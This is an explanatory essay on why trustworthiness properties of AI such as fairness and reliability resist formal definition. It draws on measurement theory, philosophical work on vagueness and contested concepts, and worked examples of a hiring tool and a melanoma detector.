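# Vague and context-dependent concepts in trustworthy AI, and the limits of defining them formally

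## What does it mean to define a trustworthiness property formally?

"Trustworthy AI" usually refers to AI systems that people have good reason to rely on. Governments, standards bodies and researchers divide this broad idea into trustworthiness properties, which are qualities people expect of a system before they rely on it, such as reliability, fairness, transparency and safety. An assessment is a judgement of whether, or to what extent, a system has such a property, made to inform a decision such as whether to deploy or certify the system. A formal definition of a property is exact enough that a stated procedure can determine whether a system has it or score the extent to which it does.

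Defining a trustworthiness property formally means picking one meaning for it and then fixing a procedure for checking whether a system has it. For example, a company with 200 applications for sales jobs might consider buying a tool to rank them, so that a recruiter can interview the top twenty applicants. If the vendor says only that the tool is fair, reliable, transparent and safe, the company learns very little, because it doesn't know what the vendor means by each word. "Fair" might mean that women and men reach the interview at the same rate, or that the best-qualified people reach it whoever they are. "Reliable" might mean that the same application gets the same rank every time, or that the people ranked highest turn out to be good at selling. "Transparent" might mean that rejected applicants are given reasons, or that an auditor can inspect the code. And it isn't obvious what "safe"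 covers in software that cannot physically hurt anybody.

*Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) distinguishes trust, an attitude that somebody takes, from trustworthiness, a quality of the thing trusted. A recruiter may trust a bad ranking tool, for example, and *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of language models in education, cites evidence that measured and perceived trustworthiness diverge. Assessors evaluate trustworthiness, which Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* as whether reliance on a system is justified for its intended use.

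### How the main frameworks divide trustworthiness

The company might look for an official list of properties to check. It would find several, and they don't match.

The *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, wrote the guidelines and added a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers in July 2020.

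The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also has a list of seven items, but a different one. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's risk management framework, treats validity and reliability as a single item that is the base for the others. Safety, privacy and fairness (which includes managing harmful bias) are separate items. The other three items are pairs: security and resilience, accountability and transparency, and explainability and interpretability. NIST is now revising this version of the framework, 1.0. According to the notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The current text explains fairness partly in terms of equity, so the wording of that item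 may change.

*Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A working group of their joint committee on information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, drew this wording from the common elements of an inventory of contributions, which may be why it is so general. Notes to the definition give examples of characteristics, from accountability to usability, and add that different ones apply depending on the context, sector and product.

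TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark for large language models by Huang and colleagues, has eight dimensions. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists them as safety, truthfulness, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. Only six of them have tests, as *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) points out, and transparency and accountability have none.

Here is where the four properties that the company asked about end up:

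| | EU expert group | NIST | ISO/IEC vocabulary | TrustLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | inside "technical robustness and safety" | paired with validity | listed, with two definitions | no dimension of that name; truthfulness and robustness are nearest |
| Fairness | joined to diversity and non-discrimination | separate item | not among the listed examples | separate dimension |
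| Transparency | separate item, includes explanation | paired with accountability; explainability is separate | listed, with two definitions | separate dimension, no test |
| Safety | joined to technical robustness | separate item | listed | separate dimension |

These differences have practical effects. If the ranking tool runs on a language model, that model could do well on every test in TrustLLM without anyone having looked at its transparency. A buyer who worked down the ISO/IEC examples would never come to fairness, unless some stakeholder turned out to expect it. (Rejected applicants presumably do. Whether they count as stakeholders in a contract between an employer and a software vendor is another thing the definition leaves to its users.)

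Later papers continue to divide trustworthiness in different ways. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), which sorts six years of workshop papers by topic, combines TrustLLM's safety and machine ethics dimensions and puts toxic language under fairness. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) use six requirements and don't list safety separately because they think it underpins the rest. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) again have eight dimensions, but theirs include capability and efficiency. None of these groupings is mistaken, because they serve different purposes and the meaning of "trustworthy" doesn't require any particular one. Whether a single coherent idea lies behind all the lists is a separate question.

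All three official documents stop well short of a formal definition. NIST takes its definition of reliability from the ISO/IEC vocabulary, which requires an item to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. Someone still has to specify the requirements, the time interval and the conditions. NIST openly leaves the choice of metrics (rules that turn observations of a system into a number) and thresholds (the values at which a system passes) to human judgement. An earlier ISO/IEC report, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), excludes the specification of levels of trustworthiness from its scope. The company can therefore choose between vocabularies but still has no way to check the vendor's answer.

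### From a word to a score

Political scientists ran into the same difficulty with words like "democracy". Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguished four levels, from concept to score, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the scheme to generative AI. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematised concept is the explicit meaning someone chooses from that range for a particular measurement, including which observable facts bear on it and how they combine. The measuring instrument is whatever produces the numbers, such as a test set, guidelines for human annotators, a classifier or a scoring rule. The measurements are the scores the instrument produces for actual cases.

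A formal definition needs both of the middle levels, a definition in words and a procedure. We need the procedure to decide any case, and the definition in words to know what the resulting number measures.

Wallach and colleagues work through the example of text that demeans social groups. They narrow the concept to particular groups and particular linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease, and then count how often the patterns occur in a system's output. When some of these researchers did such work in industry, they met the objection that their list of patterns left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". A person can raise that objection without training in machine learning, but only if they can see the list.

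Now for "fair" in the ranking tool.

The background concept of fairness covers many meanings. People who call a hiring process fair may mean that it ignores sex and ethnicity, rewards merit, applies the same rules to everyone, gives rejected applicants a hearing, or makes up for earlier disadvantage. The company has to choose among these, and Adcock and Collier describe the choice as real but limited. A vendor who defined "fair" as "returns results within a second" would be misusing the word. A vendor who chose merit could argue only that this meaning suits the purpose, not that it is what fairness really means.

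Suppose the company settles on equal chances for the equally qualified. That is still only a phrase. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a way to systematise it, building on earlier work on predictive systems. They split unfairness into a benefit or harm, the morally arbitrary factors that should make no difference to who gets it, and the morally decisive factors that may. A system *h* is fair when

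$$F^h(\cdot \mid s, d) = F^h(\cdot \mid s', d)$$

for every level *d* of the decisive factors and any two values *s* and *s′* of the arbitrary ones, where *F* is the distribution of the benefit. If the benefit is an interview, the arbitrary factor is sex and the decisive factor is qualification, the formula requires that women and men at the same level of qualification have the same probability of an interview.

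The equation is exact, but its users must decide what its terms stand for. The benefit could be a place in the top twenty, the rank itself, or the job. The arbitrary factors could include age as well as sex. The hardest choice is what to include in *d*. If "qualification" includes unbroken employment, then applicants who took two years off to raise a child count as less qualified, and the formula will never classify their lower chances as unfair. Truong and colleagues don't claim to resolve such disagreements, but their scheme requires users to write down their choices.

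The next step is to choose an instrument for measuring how qualified each applicant is. One easy option is past salary. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) uses this proxy as a cautionary example, because inferring an employee's quality from past pay carries existing gender and racial pay gaps into the measure. To see how much the choice of instrument can matter, suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply, and that the tool's top twenty are 8 women and 12 men.

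| How the assessor identifies qualified applicants | Qualified women | Qualified men | Women's interview rate | Men's interview rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work-sample test | 40 | 40 | 8/40 = 20% | 12/40 = 30% |
| Past salary above a cut-off | 32 | 48 | 8/32 = 25% | 12/48 = 25% |

All twenty interviewees count as qualified in both rows, and the tool, the shortlist and the sentence defining fairness stay the same. The gap is ten percentage points with the work-sample test but zero with past salary, because using salary excludes women who earned less for the same skill from the comparison. The instrument also has to record each applicant's sex. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, prefer that people report such information themselves and warn against inferring it from other data.

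To measure the property, the company must also choose which cases to use. Data on last year's applicants for sales jobs may be a poor guide to this year's applicants for warehouse jobs. The numbers are small too, so replacing one man on the shortlist with one qualified woman cuts the gap on the work-sample test from ten points to five. To turn the measurement into an assessment, someone still has to decide whether a gap of five or ten points is small enough to pass.

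According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both give only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype. Researchers who skip the step in between still make these choices, but inside the instrument, where hardly anyone outside the field will find them.

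The two versions of the scheme differ on whether a poor definition can make a measurement invalid, which matters a good deal for a word like "fair". Adcock and Collier judge a measurement only against the systematised concept and treat disputes about the background concept as important but separate. Wallach and colleagues also require the systematised concept to capture the most salient parts of the background concept for the measurement to be valid. Suppose the vendor defines fairness as equal treatment of applicants with equal past salaries, and measures that flawlessly. Adcock and Collier would call the measurement valid and treat any objection to the definition as a dispute about the concept, whereas for Wallach and colleagues the objection could count against the measurement itself. Their version seems better suited to assessment, since people who read the result will see the word "fair"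 and not the definition behind it.

### Why assessors want precision

Given these choices, one might ask why anyone insists on a number when an experienced recruiter could judge the shortlist.

One reason to define a trustworthiness property formally is to let buyers compare products for qualities such as reliability and safety. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, which the Slovenian standards body reissued as SIST's *Information technology* (2026), gives this as a purpose of shared concepts. If one vendor reports a fairness gap based on work samples and a competitor reports one based on salaries, a buyer can't tell from the figures which product is fairer. Explicit definitions don't make the figures comparable, but they let the buyer see that the vendors measured different things.

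A related reason to define a property formally is to make assessments of it repeatable. The ISO/IEC vocabulary requires that expectations be met verifiably, which it explains in terms of measurability and objective evidence. Two recruiters who judge fairness by intuition may disagree about a shortlist, with no way to show each other where the difference lies. If auditors follow the same written procedure on the same data, they should get the same result, and if they don't, they can check each step to find out why.

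A formal definition also makes vendors more accountable. A vendor that promised a gap of under five points on a named test can't later say it meant something else, as it could if it had promised only a "fair" tool. But exactness doesn't guarantee accountability. Jacobs and Wallach describe the value-added models that many US school districts used to score teachers from changes in their pupils' test results. The formulas were exact, yet districts used the scores to decide whether teachers kept their jobs, often without giving them any way to contest the result. Precision helps the people a system affects only if they can see the definition and challenge it.

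The last reason is legal certainty. A company wants to know whether using the tool will break the law before it switches it on, and a certifier needs criteria that it can apply to every applicant in the same way. Such criteria are still being developed. *International Standards on AI*, a page by the international organisation for legal metrology (OIML), lists a draft standard, ISO/IEC 42007, on how to design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, which was open for comments until 3 November 2026. Where a statute only uses the word "fair" or "appropriate", somebody has to specify what that requires, and who does so depends on the law.

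## In what ways can the meaning of such a word be unsettled?

Anyone defining "fair" or "reliable" should first find out why people disagree about the word. They may attach different meanings to it, share a meaning but differ over a close case, or want different things from, for example, a hiring process. A more exact definition helps with only some of these disagreements.

### Several meanings, settings and scales

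Ambiguity is the easiest to deal with. A word is ambiguous when it has two or more separate meanings, as "child" can mean a person's offspring of any age or a young person. In software, an engineer may call an update transparent because users don't notice it, while an auditor calls a system transparent because people can see how it works. If the vendor of the ranking tool promises transparency, the company can ask which kind it means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that a speaker can clear up this kind of ambiguity without departing from the ordinary use of the word.

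Other words are context-dependent. They have one meaning, but whether they apply depends on the purpose, users, setting or standard. The same man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. A chatbot that answers questions about drug doses frankly may be safe for hospital pharmacists and unsafe for twelve-year-olds, so two assessors can reach opposite verdicts without disagreeing if they have different users in mind. Naming the users removes that apparent conflict, but "safe for twelve-year-olds" still has doubtful cases, just as "tall for a jockey" does.

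A word can also depend on several dimensions. Suppose that tool A scores 90 for coping with misspelt applications and 60 for coping with unusual page layouts, while tool B scores 70 and 75. If both scores count equally, A is more robust, with an average of 75 against 72.5. If layouts count double, B is more robust, with about 73 against 70. Publishing a single robustness score therefore means choosing the weights first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the example of two reddish patches that differ in hue, brightness and saturation, where we may be unable to say which is redder.

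A word's meaning can also be unsettled because the word is vague. In everyday speech, "vague" covers almost any uncertainty, such as a vague memory of a trip (an example from Égré's *Vagueness*, 2026). Philosophers use it more narrowly, for words with borderline cases. "Reliable" is vague in this sense, but "loses fewer than half of all applications" hardly is, even though a buyer learns very little from it.

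A doubtful case is borderline in the full sense only if the doubt remains once the facts are known. If a tool has lost none of 1,000 test applications, it might lose one in 2,000 or one in 20,000, and more testing could show which. But if everyone knows that it loses exactly one in 900 and still can't say whether it is reliable, more testing won't help. The vendor can't settle the question by explaining what it meant, either, as it could with an ambiguity. If it declares that "reliable" means losing at most one application in 1,000, it has given the word a new, sharper meaning for a special purpose.

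### The sorites argument

Vague words cause a deeper problem, because they seem to let someone start with a plainly reliable tool and conclude that a plainly unreliable one is reliable too. The argument is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap". Historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. In the traditional version, one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so no number of grains makes a heap.

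For the ranking tool, count it as a failure whenever the tool loses an application, so that nobody ever sees it. The argument then runs:

1. A tool that loses one application in 10,000 is reliable.
2. If a tool that loses one in 10,000 is reliable, so is a tool that loses one in 9,999.
3. If a tool that loses one in 9,999 is reliable, so is a tool that loses one in 9,998.
4. And so on, down to: if a tool that loses one in 21 is reliable, so is a tool that loses one in 20.
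5. Therefore, a tool that loses one application in 20 is reliable.

With 200 applicants, a tool like that would lose ten of them on average. Yet the first premise looks true, and so does each of the 9,980 "if" premises. The step from 10,000 to 9,999 adds about one lost application in 100 million, and even the last and largest step adds only about half an application in 200. (The argument would be weaker if it went all the way to a tool that loses everything. The paradox needs neighbouring cases to differ only slightly, and the difference between losing every second application and losing all of them is not slight.)

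If *R(n)* stands for "a tool that loses one application in *n* is reliable", the "if" premises amount to one general premise:

$$R(n) \rightarrow R(n-1) \quad \text{for every } n \text{ from } 21 \text{ to } 10{,}000$$

In classical logic, anyone who accepts the first premise and rejects the conclusion must accept that there is an exact number at which a tool stops being reliable. Perhaps a tool that loses one application in 1,734 is reliable and a tool that loses one in 1,733 isn't. The main theories of vagueness differ over how to interpret this result.

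**Epistemicism.** Epistemicists, most prominently Timothy Williamson, accept the result. They hold that one of the "if" premises is false, and that vagueness is our ignorance of which one. Williamson explains this ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. A person can know that a tool is reliable only if a very slightly worse tool would be reliable too, since otherwise the verdict is right by luck. So nobody can know whether a tool right beside the boundary is reliable.

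The main objection to epistemicism is that it seems incredible that loose everyday talk fixed a boundary at 1,734. Epistemicists reply that their critics overestimate how much of a word's meaning speakers decide deliberately. On Williamson's account, the boundary depends on how a great many speakers are disposed to use the word, and it is unpredictable in the way long-range weather is. Some epistemicists also argue that someone who bets against each of the 9,980 possible boundaries in turn must lose one of the bets, because otherwise the tools would never stop being reliable. This won't persuade an opponent who thinks there is no fact about where the tools stop being reliable.

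**Supervaluationism**, which Kit Fine developed in 1975, holds that "reliable" has many permissible sharpenings, or ways of drawing an exact boundary for it. One puts the limit at one lost application in 500, another at one in 1,000, and another at one in 3,000. A sentence is true if it is true on every permissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Each sharpening makes exactly one "if" premise false, but which one varies, so no "if" premise is false outright, though some aren't true. The general premise is false because it fails on every sharpening.

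Supervaluationists must then say that reliability stops at some number, although it is not true of any particular number that reliability stops there. Critics object that this looks like the epistemicists' hidden boundary. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would have to be at some particular number, and their theory implies that no number qualifies. Rosanna Keefe (2000) grants that this is counterintuitive but argues that the theory does better overall than its rivals. Fine himself has since changed his mind, and argued in 2020 that a case is borderline only relative to a range of cases.

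**Degree theories** hold that truth comes in degrees, usually represented by numbers from 0 to 1. "This tool is reliable" might be true to degree 1 for a tool that loses one application in 10,000, with the degree falling gradually towards 0 as the losses increase. An "if" premise in the middle of the series is then very slightly less than fully true, though not false, because its second half is slightly less true than its first. Each shortfall is negligible, but thousands of them can add up to a false conclusion.

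Critics ask where the numbers come from, and why a claim should be true to degree 0.62 and not 0.63. They also complain that the theory replaces one artificial line with infinitely many. As Mark Sainsbury puts it, "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". A degree theorist can answer that the numbers are only a model, just as a polygon with enough sides is a good model of a circle, although a circle has no straight sides.

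Contextualists such as Hans Kamp and Diana Raffman argue that what a vague word applies to shifts as a speaker works through the series. Raffman predicted that people who had switched from "blue" to "green" along a row of colour patches would, on going back, call some patches green that they had just called blue. An experiment she ran with two psychologists confirmed this. If auditors behave the same way, their verdict on a middling tool could depend on whether they started with the best tools or the worst. Critics reply that this explains how people behave when they face the paradox but does not refute the argument behind it.

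An assessor who adds a third verdict, "borderline", between reliable and unreliable still has to say where the borderline tools begin, which is no easier than saying where the reliable ones end. "Borderline" has borderline cases of its own, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. This is a problem for supervaluationists, who need to say which sharpenings are permissible, and for degree theorists, who need to say where full truth stops. Michael Tye responds by stating the theory itself in vague language.

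Other philosophers, including Crispin Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion, and Raffman observes that people don't ordinarily talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that such phrases are confusing but meaningful. In practice, a middle verdict gives the assessor two thresholds to justify instead of one. It can still be worth having, because a tool that narrowly misses the threshold for passing goes to a human reviewer instead of being rejected immediately.

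### Unforeseen cases

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a different sort of gap, which he called open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his example of a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. The way people have used the word so far doesn't decide whether such an animal is still a cat. Even "gold" is open in this way, because somebody might discover a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can foresee all the directions in which a definition will need extending.

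Some cases of open texture appear when things that used to occur together start to occur separately. People could once assume that the woman who produced an egg also carried the child, so they didn't have to decide which of the two made her the "mother". The meaning of "human review" might become unsettled in the same way. Suppose a vendor promises that a human reviews every rejection, at a time when whoever makes the decision has always read the application. Later, AI assistants read the applications and draft the reasons, and recruiters click "approve". The old use of the phrase doesn't settle whether a human has reviewed the rejection.

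Shapiro and Roberts say that a community can decide such a case one way or the other, let the word have both uses, or coin new terms, such as "gestational mother". The company might start to distinguish "human-read" from "human-approved" rejections. Some open texture can remain even then.

Ben-Yami (2025) objects that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The cat passage gives grounds for the objection, since it begins with the question of whether someone who looks into the next room can be certain there's a cat there. Shapiro and Roberts advise readers not to put too much weight on that wording, and the recruiter's case suggests they're right, because everyone may know exactly what the recruiter did and still not know whether to call it a human review.

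### Words that describe and evaluate

Some words used in assessments also carry praise or blame. Philosophers call concepts such as *generous* and *cruel* "thick", and Bernard Williams gave a well-known account of them in 1985. *Thick Concepts and Variability* (Väyrynen 2011) says that thick concepts somehow "hold together" evaluation and description, unlike thin ones such as *good* and *wrong*. To call somebody cruel is to say that they enjoy making others suffer, and normally to condemn them for it. Philosophers are interested partly in whether such concepts cast doubt on the distinction between facts and values, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*.

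"Biased" often works as a thick term in an audit. An auditor who calls the ranking tool biased against women reports a difference in how it treats women and men, and criticises that difference. The vendor may accept the figures but reject the word. Väyrynen's *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* describes the standard view, that the evaluation is part of what a thick word means. The alternative is that speakers only convey the evaluation when they use the word. The choice between these views makes little difference to an assessor. If a standard defines "biased" as "showing a gap of more than five percentage points", it fixes the description, but people who read the verdict will still take it as a criticism.

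A thick concept can be clear, as most people recognize cruelty when they see it. Difficulty arises when people agree on a description but disagree about whether what it describes deserves the praise or blame the word expresses.

### Essentially contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that for some concepts, such as art and democracy, proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a bowling game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction, others on swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays best, and they try to win over the other teams' supporters. They disagree about which team is best and also about what counts as playing best.

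Gallie set seven conditions for such a concept:

1. It credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts in different orders of importance without contradicting themselves.
4. Changing circumstances can modify what counts as the achievement, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some grasp of their criteria.
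6. All sides trace the concept back to an exemplar, such as a tradition, whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that the continuing competition between them sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

Gallie's first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. He added the last two to rule out concepts that are "radically confused", because people might be using the same word for different concepts without realising it. He treats a shared exemplar as evidence that they are arguing about the same concept.

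One of his examples is social justice, which is close to fairness in hiring. He found two popular descriptions of it. In one, people should get what they merit. In the other, people should cooperate to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life and share what they produce so that everyone who cooperates has such a life. A company that held the merit view would want the tool to find the strongest applications, while one that held the other view might want it to favour people who have been out of work the longest.

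Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, distinguish six conceptions of justice and apply them to COMPAS, a system that estimates how likely offenders are to offend again. They ask how someone would design a system for such decisions under each conception. On the free-market view, the system would put a price on liberty, much as the US bail system already does before trial, rather than predict anything. On the socialist view, the designer would start from what detention interrupts, such as earning a living and keeping a home. The thought experiment shows that people with different ideas of justice may disagree about what such a system is for, even before they consider its error rates, though it can't show how judges or defendants actually divide over COMPAS.

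### Telling the kinds apart

An assessor can often diagnose a disagreement by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether it survives.

| What the assessor finds | What it points to | What may end the disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It ends once the speakers say which meaning they intend | ambiguity | asking them |
| It ends once everyone has the same users, purpose and setting in mind | context dependence | writing these down |
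| People agree on every score but not on the overall ranking | several dimensions | agreeing on weights |
| People agree on the clear cases and differ only near the boundary | vagueness | a threshold |
| Nobody disagreed until a new kind of case turned up | open texture | a decision, or a new term |
| People accept the description but not the praise or blame | a thick concept | arguing about the evaluation separately |
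| Informed people disagree about central cases, even in a fixed setting | contestedness | possibly nothing |

Waldron contrasts vagueness with contestedness in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* People who disagree about whether something is green or blue usually have a borderline, blue-green thing in front of them. People who disagree about democracy may disagree about the United States, which some regard as a model democracy and others don't, because they think it does too little to empower its worst-off members. Similarly, a hiring tool might predict sales performance perfectly and rank applicants by nothing else. People who equate fairness with merit will consider it a model of fairness, while those who think fair hiring makes up for earlier disadvantage may consider it a model of unfairness, and neither side will consider it a borderline case.

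The test requires informed people because a disagreement about a central case can be a disagreement about facts. If one side believes that the tool reads names and the other believes that it doesn't, somebody should check its inputs first. It also helps to ask how attached people are to their criteria. *Law Is Not (Best Considered) an Essentially Contested Concept* discusses whether the CN Tower in Toronto is a building. Spelling out the criteria would probably end that argument, since hardly anybody cares deeply about the criteria for buildings. The same is likely true of arguments over whether a late ranking counts as a "failure", but spelling out the criteria often won't end arguments over fair hiring.

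A word can also be unsettled in several ways at once. "Fair" is contested, and even people who have agreed to measure it by the gap in interview rates can find a gap of five percentage points borderline.

### Does "essentially contested" explain a dispute?

The label is easy to overuse. Waldron searched a legal database and found that writers had applied it to bankruptcy, boycotts, prostitution and textuality, among many other things. They often meant little more than that people disagree strongly and show no sign of stopping, which does not explain the dispute.

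The idea of essential contestability explains more when Gallie's conditions show why a dispute lasts. "Fair", as people use it of hiring tools, meets the first five quite well. It is a term of praise, it covers several things that people can rank differently, and the people who use it know that others disagree. The sixth condition, which requires an original exemplar, is harder to judge. The exemplar could be the history of campaigns against discrimination, or the old principle of treating like cases alike, which Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka trace to Aristotle. Either is loose, though Gallie accepted something just as loose for democracy. The seventh condition would require some reason to think that competition between definitions of fairness improves hiring, and doesn't just let each vendor pick the metric that makes its product look good.

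The conditions are open to doubt. Theorists also call "genocide" and "coercion" essentially contestable, as Väyrynen (2014) notes in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, even though neither word credits anybody with a valued achievement. *Law Is Not (Best Considered) an Essentially Contested Concept* observes that theorists routinely drop one or more of the conditions, and concludes that the label is a framework that should be used only where it improves understanding. On that view, a concept can also stop being essentially contested if its users come to agree.

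Gallie thought that no general principle could decide between the rival uses, but he didn't think the arguments were pointless. Evidence can carry weight even with people it doesn't convert, and it can give a waverer a good reason to change sides. For example, someone who uses salary to measure merit should worry about the pay gaps built into past salaries. That person may switch to the work-sample test and still reject any compensation for earlier disadvantage. This settles one part of the dispute about fairness while the central disagreement continues, so calling the concept essentially contested is not a good reason to stop arguing.

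Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as contested would take their opponents more seriously and argue better. He also considered that people who lose hope of persuading everyone might turn to force, but he did not think this was a reason to hide that the concept is contested.

### What a threshold can settle

Suppose the company decides to accept only tools that lose at most one application in 1,000. It will reject a tool that loses one in 999, though that tool is practically as good as one that passes. The line is arbitrary, but people who disagreed about the tools near it can accept it because it matches everyone's judgement of the clear cases, and no one's idea of what reliability is for depends on exactly where the line falls.

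People may disagree about whether a hiring tool is fair even if it keeps the gap between women's and men's interview rates within five percentage points. Someone who thinks a fair tool ignores sex altogether may object to judging it by the gap at all, and someone who wants to make up for past exclusion may want women to have the higher rate. Lowering the limit from five points to three would not satisfy either person.

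Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, argues that precision resolves vagueness, but that laying down a single correct definition of a contested concept impoverishes it. The second claim may be too strong for a company that has to shortlist job applicants by a deadline. The company can adopt one definition of "fair" for that round of hiring and explain its choice, without claiming that the definition covers everything people mean by the word.

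A wrong diagnosis can cause problems in either direction. If the company treats the choice between losing one application in 900 and one in 1,000 as a clash of values, it may spend months consulting people about a difference of one application in 9,000. If it treats fairness as a matter of finding the right number, it may leave the choice to an engineer, who may not notice that it is a choice between rival ideas of fairness.

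## Can a system be reliable without saying for what and where?

Reliability, accuracy and robustness are relations between a system, a task and a set of conditions, so a claim about the system alone is incomplete. People can call a coffee machine reliable without saying more, because everyone assumes they mean making coffee in a kitchen. Leaving the task and conditions unstated is riskier with an AI system, because a hospital and the maker of a phone app may run the same software on very different people, and it can work for one group and fail for the other. Adding a success rate doesn't complete the claim, because the rate depends on which cases it includes.

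### Which cases to count

Suppose a recruiter wants to know how likely the ranking tool is to misjudge one applicant, Anna. The tool misjudges 4% of all applicants, 15% of those who are changing careers, and 2% of those with a degree. Anna is changing careers and has a degree, so the recruiter has three different answers, all based on correct figures. This is an example of the reference class problem. We can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification (Hájek, 2007, *The reference class problem is your problem too*).

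The recruiter could look only at career changers with degrees. But perhaps only six of them have ever applied, and Anna differs from those six in age and experience. The narrowest class contains only Anna, so its error rate is either 0% or 100%, and the recruiter can't know which in advance.

Philosophers usually raise this problem against defining probability as frequency. Hájek argues that it also affects versions of the other main accounts, including those that treat probability as degree of belief. He thinks part of the problem disappears if we accept that probability is fundamentally conditional. On this view, there is a probability that the tool misjudges Anna given that she is changing careers, and another given that she has a degree, but none that is independent of such conditions. The recruiter still has to decide which one to act on. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem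 at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem when a system makes predictions about many people at once, but they can't solve it for an individual.

Epistemologists have a counterpart, the generality problem, which arises for process reliabilism. This is the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, imagine Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. The process in her eyes and brain is an instance of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. It is also an instance of judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a window pane), which is generally unreliable. The theory doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified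 until someone specifies which type of process matters.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts, and not presuppose the answer by using types such as "belief based on adequate evidence". They conclude that common sense, science and context all fail to provide such a principle. For instance, a hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Bishop replies that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, and PhilArchive's overview of the debate reports no agreed solution.

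An assessor has an easier task than a reliabilist, because the assessor only has to choose a class of cases that suits one decision. But the assessor still needs a principle for choosing it. Conee and Feldman compare an unexplained "relevant type" to the claim that horses win races by being "the suitable type" of horse, when the speaker decides what counts as suitable after seeing which horse won. A vendor does much the same thing by testing a tool on twelve kinds of application and then advertising its success rate on the best of them.

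### A melanoma detector in two places

Suppose software checks photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Its sensitivity is 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the people who have melanoma. Its specificity is 95%, meaning it clears 95% of the people who don't. A hospital uses it in a clinic where 20% of patients have melanoma, and a health service offers it to the general public, where 0.1% of people do.

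| | Clinic (1,000 patients) | General public (100,000 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with melanoma | 200 | 100 |
| Melanomas detected | 180 | 90 |
| Melanomas missed | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 40 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180/220, about 82% | 90/5,085, about 1.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | about 95% |
| Accuracy of a program that always answers "no melanoma" | 80% | 99.9% |

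If *p* is the proportion of people with melanoma, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.90\,p}{0.90\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

so it depends on the patients as well as on the software. In the clinic, an alarm is a strong reason to suspect melanoma. Among the general public, about 98 alarms in 100 are false. The overall accuracy hides this difference and is even slightly higher where the alarms are nearly always wrong. It also ranks the detector below a program that never finds a melanoma.

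*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) begins with a skin cancer app whose makers claim "99.8% accuracy". The headline of the news report it cites specifies accuracy "in ruling out cancer", which may mean that the figure covers only the people the app clears. The detector in the table would score 99.99% by that measure among the general public, and the program that always answers "no melanoma" would score 99.9%.

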